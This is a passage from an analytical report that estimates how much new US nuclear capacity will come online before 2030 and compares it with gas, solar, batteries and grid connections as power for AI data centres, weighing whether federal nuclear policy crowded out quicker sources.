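Trump's orders deserve only limited credit for this. Holtec announced its plan in 2022, and Constellation followed in 2024. The DOE has since lent Constellation $1 billion and kept paying out a Biden-era loan to Holtec, which presumably helped. But a restart takes about three years even when it goes well, so one that an owner first considered in May 2025 would have opened in about 2028. Few candidates remain, because owners have dismantled many of the other closed reactors.

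### More power from running reactors

The DOE has much larger goals for uprates, which increase the output of existing reactors. Executive Order 14302 called for 5 GW but left the date unclear, and in March 2026 the DOE started a programme with targets of 2.5 GW by 2027 and a total of 5 GW by 2029. An uprate can involve fitting a better turbine, replacing the steam generators or improving the control systems, and the owner may need the NRC's permission to run the reactor at a higher power.

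The largest projects announced so far fall well short of these goals.

| Owner | New capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation, with Google | 890 MW at 11 reactors | First by 2028, all before the end of 2032 |
| Constellation, with Amazon | About 190 MW | Not announced |
| Constellation, with Meta | 30 MW at Clinton | Not announced |
| Vistra | 433 MW at three plants | NRC applications between 2029 and 2032 |
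| Southern Company | 345 MW at six reactors | Not announced |

These add up to about 1.9 GW, which is less than the DOE wanted by 2027 and under two-fifths of its goal for 2029. Much of it will arrive after 2030. The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B* gives the dates for Google's and Vistra's projects, and on those dates Vistra can add very little before 2030. Other owners may be planning smaller uprates, but they would need to add several gigawatts very quickly to meet the 2029 goal.

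Money is probably not the main problem. The DOE has offered conditional loans of up to $4.2 billion to Vistra and up to $5 billion to Constellation. Constellation says it has not made a final decision on every uprate its loan could cover. It expects to spend more than $4.3 billion on the 890 megawatts for Google, or about $4,800 per kilowatt, roughly a third of Vogtle's cost per kilowatt.

Google and Constellation say in their joint release that uprates avoid the "multi-year timelines" of new plants, but their own programme will take about six years from its announcement in October 2026. It still looks like a better choice than a new reactor for anyone who wants power soon, because some of the electricity should arrive by 2028.

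Headlines about nuclear deals can mislead by combining existing output with new supply. Under the same agreement, Google will also buy 2,700 megawatts from plants that Constellation already runs, which is three-quarters of the 3,590 megawatts in the two contracts. This gives Google a secure supply, but the grid gains nothing unless a plant would otherwise have closed. Similarly, the DOE says Vistra's project would preserve nearly 4,000 megawatts, but that is existing output, and the uprates would add only 433 megawatts.

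### The total before 2030

The table below excludes existing output sold to new buyers. It assumes that Google's uprates arrive evenly from 2028 to 2032 and that Southern Company finishes its uprates before 2030. It also excludes Vistra's uprates and those for Amazon and Meta, because there is no good reason to expect them before 2030.

| Year | New supply | Planned | Delivered by 30 November 2026 |
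|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Test reactors | 0 | 0 |
| 2027 | Palisades (805 MW), Crane (835 MW), Aalo in Idaho (10 MW) | 1,650 MW | 0 |
| 2028 | Google's uprates (about 180 MW), first Army reactor (up to 5 MW) | About 185 MW | 0 |
| 2029 | Duane Arnold (615 MW), Google's uprates (about 180 MW), other military microreactors (20 MW) | About 815 MW | 0 |
| Not announced | Southern Company's uprates | 345 MW | None reported |
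| **Total** | | **About 3,000 MW** | **0** |

The total depends heavily on the uprates. If the DOE reached its goal of 5 GW by 2029, the total would be about 7.3 GW. If no uprates were finished in time and Duane Arnold were delayed until 2030, it would be under 1.7 GW. The lower total seems more likely, given how far the announced projects fall short of the DOE's goal and how late Palisades already is.

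The 3 GW of nuclear capacity that the US is likely to add before 2030 would produce an average of 2.7 GW at 90 percent of full output. That could run about one site the size of Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest planned AI data centre, which should reach 2.3 GW in 2028. Even if every project were on time, the capacity planned for 2027 would cover only about 70 percent of that 2.3 GW.

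Nuclear power can therefore do very little for someone who expects AGI by the end of 2027. The 1,650 megawatts planned by then is about 3 percent of the 50 GW that Anthropic wanted for AI, and all but 10 megawatts of it would come from restarts that owners had planned before Trump signed the orders. The table is also consistent with the premise that new reactors will deliver nearly all their power in the 2030s or later, since newly built reactors supply only about 35 of its 3,000 megawatts.

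## What else can power AI data centres before 2030

Nuclear projects will add only about 3 GW before 2030, so AI companies will have to get nearly all of their new electricity from other sources. The nuclear orders look less odd if the government's energy policy also promoted quicker sources than if it neglected or obstructed them.

### How long the alternatives take

Each alternative has its own bottleneck. The waits below are for the United States in 2026.

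| Source | Typical wait | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine, ordered now | Three to six years or more | Factory capacity |
| Smaller gas turbine | 18 months to three years, sometimes five | Factory capacity, air permits |
| Used turbines and gas engines | Usually shorter, with no reliable average | Few used machines for sale, air permits |
| Solar with batteries | Shorter than for a new gas plant | Grid connections, federal policy |
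| Grid connection for a new data centre | About four years | Transformers and power lines |
| Flexible demand | No wait for a power plant | Owners' reluctance to leave chips idle |

Until recently, natural gas was the obvious choice for adding power quickly. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consultancy Grid Strategies, still called it "the new source to beat" in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Power a Distant Solution to Data Center Needs* (2026). But gas plants need turbines, and turbine manufacturers cannot keep up with orders. The average wait rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. By November 2026 the wait in the United States had reached six years, a Wood Mackenzie analyst said in Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting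 for used turbines*.

Lao Mein's 2024 estimate of two to three years for a whole gas plant is therefore much too short for a new order. At the 2025 average delivery time, a turbine ordered on the day Trump signed the nuclear orders would arrive in spring 2030. One ordered in December 2026 would arrive at the end of 2032, and builders would still have to install it. A large reactor takes more than seven years even if it is licensed quickly and built as fast as reactors in China. Gas is still faster, but by less than people usually assume.

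The manufacturers' figures are broadly consistent with this. Siemens Energy gives lead times of "three years or more" (Penrod, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026). In July, GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). It expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year (Teleborsa, *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre*, 2026). Factories worldwide can make 60 to 70 GW of turbines a year, while orders exceed 100 GW.

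Gas will still add a lot of power before 2030, because buyers who ordered turbines early have places in the queue. Even at today's production rate, factories would ship nearly 200 GW of gas turbines worldwide between 2027 and 2029. But faster federal permitting would not increase turbine production.

Companies that cannot wait are buying smaller or older machines. In April 2026, Crusoe, Aalo's partner in Idaho, ordered 13 turbines based on jet engines that can together supply 650 megawatts, compared with the 10 megawatts planned from Aalo's reactor. Since spring 2025, the Finnish company Wartsila has taken orders from US data centres for about 3 gigawatts of gas-engine generators. That is as much as all the nuclear capacity planned before 2030, though the figure counts orders rather than deliveries.

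Smaller and used turbines offer only limited help. Bobby Noble of EPRI said in March that the wait for smaller turbines was 18 to 36 months, but a broker told Reuters in November that some 14.5-megawatt models now take five years. Used turbines can have unclear maintenance histories, and an analyst at Enverus, an energy research firm, doubted that they could make up for much of the delay. Owners of any gas generator may also have to wait for an air permit.

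Solar farms and batteries avoid the wait for gas turbines. S&P Global (2026) lists shorter development times, favourable costs and federal tax incentives among the reasons developers are building so many of them. But supplying solar power at all hours takes a lot of equipment. If solar panels average a quarter of their full output, a data centre that draws a constant 1 GW needs about 4 GW of panels. If the sun shines for eight hours a day, the data centre also needs about 16 gigawatt-hours of storage for the other 16 hours, or 4 GW of four-hour batteries. Cloudy weeks would require still more equipment, or backup gas generators.

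Most solar farms have no batteries on site and rely on the grid when their output falls. Only a little over 16 percent of the large-scale solar capacity added by September 2026 shared a site with working batteries, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026). The share is above 30 percent in developers' plans for 2027 and 2028.

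A new data centre that relies on the grid has to wait for a connection, which Gramlich said utilities want four years to provide. Transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, an opinion piece from a research institute at New York University. A shortage of transformers can delay a data centre even when the region has enough power plants.

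A data centre might be able to connect sooner if its owner agreed to use less electricity when the grid is busiest, which the industry calls demand response. If a 1 GW site halved its demand during the 100 busiest hours of the year, it would give up less than 0.6 percent of its annual electricity. The owner would lose revenue while chips sat idle, but losing the equivalent of 50 hours of computing a year seems worthwhile if the site can open even a month earlier. The utility would need to be confident that the owner would cut demand when asked.

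### What developers planned to build in 2026

In February 2026, developers planned to add 86 GW of large-scale capacity that year, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). That would be a record, up from 53 GW in 2025. Pendleton and Schuessler mistakenly cite the same report for a total of "over 90 GW". Their own figures for solar, batteries, wind and gas match the EIA's and add up to 85.5 GW.

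Capacity overstates how much electricity some of these sources supply. The law firm Foley & Lardner points out that gas plants typically run at a much higher share of their full output than solar farms do. Batteries only store electricity from other sources. The table uses rough assumptions about how much each source runs.

| Source | Planned for 2026 | Assumed share of full output | Average output |
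|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 25 percent | 10.9 GW |
| Batteries | 24 GW | Storage only | None |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | 35 percent | 4.1 GW |
| Gas | 6.3 GW | 50 percent | 3.2 GW |
| **Total** | **85.5 GW** | | **About 18 GW** |

One year of these additions would therefore supply nearly seven times the 2.7 GW average expected from all the nuclear projects due before 2030. It would also be about twice the yearly growth that EPRI and Epoch AI forecast in US power demand from AI up to 2030. AI companies won't get all of it, since homes and factories also need more power and some of the new plants will replace old ones.

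Some projects will also be late. EIA (2025) reported in August 2025 that developers planned to add 64 GW that year, and they finished about 83 percent of it. The same rate in 2026 would reduce the average output in the table to about 15 GW. EIA (2026) reported that operators added 8.3 GW of batteries in the first half of 2026 and planned to add 14 GW in the second. Even if they add all of it, the year's battery total will be slightly below February's plan.

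Battery operators plan to add 26 GW in 2027 but only 14 GW in 2028. Part of this drop may be because batteries can be built quickly, so developers aiming for late 2028 may not have reported their projects yet.

### What federal policy sped up and what it slowed down

Trump has tried to speed up gas, coal and geothermal power as well as nuclear. He declared an energy emergency on his first day in office, and in July 2025 he opened federal land to data centres and to all four kinds of power plant. Taylor and Reolfi (2026) report in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* that owners are retiring coal plants more slowly, which keeps existing power on the grid.

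In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, the largest technology companies promised the White House to "build, bring, or buy" the power their data centres need. Pendleton and Schuessler call the pledge "legally toothless" and say some of the companies were already doing this before it. Several of the companies have sought or received state permits for gas generators at their data centres. States can also help directly, as Texas has done with more than $5 billion in loans for new gas plants.

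Trump ended much of the support that wind and solar had received under Biden. White House officials said that gas, coal and nuclear power were "the only viable way" to meet AI's demand, and a spokeswoman blamed Biden's policies for higher electricity prices (Washington Examiner's *Experts bristle at Trump’s fix for AI-driven electricity price spikes*). The White House has a point about reliability, since solar farms can't supply data centres at night. But more than 90 percent of the capacity that developers planned to add in 2026 was solar, wind or batteries. The EIA also expects renewables to meet most of the growth in demand (Walton, 2026, *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by*).

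Some of the sharpest critics were Republicans or worked in the nuclear industry. Two Republican energy lobbyists told the Washington Examiner in October 2025 that the administration's attitude to renewables was probably pushing up electricity prices. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that nuclear plants on federal land would help with those prices. Another lobbyist, with close ties to the nuclear industry, called his remarks "MAGA nonsense", and a former congressional aide said nuclear power was "not going to ride in and save the day" within a year.

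How much clean power the administration's policy has prevented is hard to estimate. Taylor and Reolfi, writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, found that developers cancelled 13.1 GW of planned clean power in 2025, or 4.7 percent of the total, compared with 2.9 percent of planned fossil-fuel capacity. If all 13.1 GW had been solar, it would have produced an average of about 3.3 GW, more than the nuclear projects will add before 2030. But clean-power cancellations have been rising since 2022, when Biden was president, and developers sometimes drop projects for their own reasons. Federal policy probably explains only some of these cancellations, though it may also have discouraged projects that were never announced.

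### Whether electricity limits AI before 2028

The think tank CSIS calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress" in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*. There is good evidence that power delays data centres. According to NYU DRI, nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 was facing delay or cancellation, mainly for lack of electrical equipment.

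Supplies are also tight in some regions. The grid operator PJM holds auctions that pay plant owners in advance to be available. Its auction for 2028/2029 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for a reliable supply, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026* (2026). That is about eight times the output of Crane. The economist Juan Arismendi-Zambrano argues in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* that the problem is mostly local, because companies build large data centres faster than utilities can upgrade the grid around them.

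A shortage can delay many data centres without slowing the companies closest to AGI. If half of the 12 GW opened on time, the 6 GW added in one year would still exceed what all US AI was using in 2025. Epoch AI also found that the largest AI data centres have kept growing quickly. Under CSIS's own "Watt's Law", AI capability depends on efficiency as well as power, so better chips and software can partly make up for a shortage.

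The leading developers can also take a larger share of existing computing. According to Epoch AI, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use only a minority of the world's AI computing, and their growing revenue lets them expand faster than the total. A developer that went from 10 to 20 percent of the total would double its computing without any new power plants. But Epoch AI says the top developers may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on growth in the total.

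Electricity therefore probably won't decide whether AGI arrives by the end of 2027, although it could shift the date by some months and determine which companies can compete. It is more likely to be a serious limit after 2028. For an official who expected AGI by 2027, this weakens the case for treating any power plant as urgent, including those that can be built quickly.

### Whether nuclear policy displaced quicker sources

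The nuclear orders could have made matters worse by taking money, staff or sites from quicker projects. The most likely place for this is the DOE's loan office. In its 2026 budget, the administration asked Congress for $30 billion of new lending authority, mainly for nuclear power, grid upgrades and plants that can run at any hour. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said nuclear power will be the largest use of the office's funds.

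The loan office cannot use the same lending authority for both a reactor and a power line, so lending for one could displace lending for the other. But this would matter only if the office ran short of lending authority and turned away quicker projects, and Pendleton and Schuessler report no case of this. Two of the office's nuclear loans went to restarts, which are among the quicker options. Technology companies also have far more money than the office.

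The $80 billion partnership with Westinghouse draws partly on the $500 billion that Japan pledged for American energy infrastructure. Even if Japan funded the whole partnership, 84 percent of its pledge would remain for other projects. NextEra also has Japanese and Korean backing for the 16.5 GW of gas power it plans for AI data centres.

There is even less evidence that nuclear power competes with gas and solar for staff. The NRC does not license gas plants or solar farms, and it has been losing staff rather than taking them from other agencies. Reactor safety specialists could do little to shorten the wait for a gas turbine.

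Trump's July 2025 order opened federal land to gas and geothermal plants too, and the DOE accepted data-centre proposals that used other kinds of energy, so finding sites is not an obvious problem either. Adam Stein told the Washington Examiner that building on federal land avoids some local permits. Other experts doubted that developers would want much of the land, because many areas lack water or are far from power lines.

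Nuclear policy took up some of senior officials' time, and nobody outside the government can tell what they would otherwise have done with it. But the evidence suggests that the money, staff and sites for the nuclear orders came mostly from separate agencies and budgets.

This weakens the practical form of the mismatch argument as a criticism of the orders. Officials who wanted more power before 2030 did have better options, such as batteries, solar farms, smaller gas generators and quicker grid connections. But cancelling the orders would probably have produced little extra electricity from them. The argument is much stronger against the administration's treatment of wind and solar. An official who believed that AI needed power by 2027 would have had little reason to discourage two of the main sources of new electricity, whether or not the government was also trying to build reactors.
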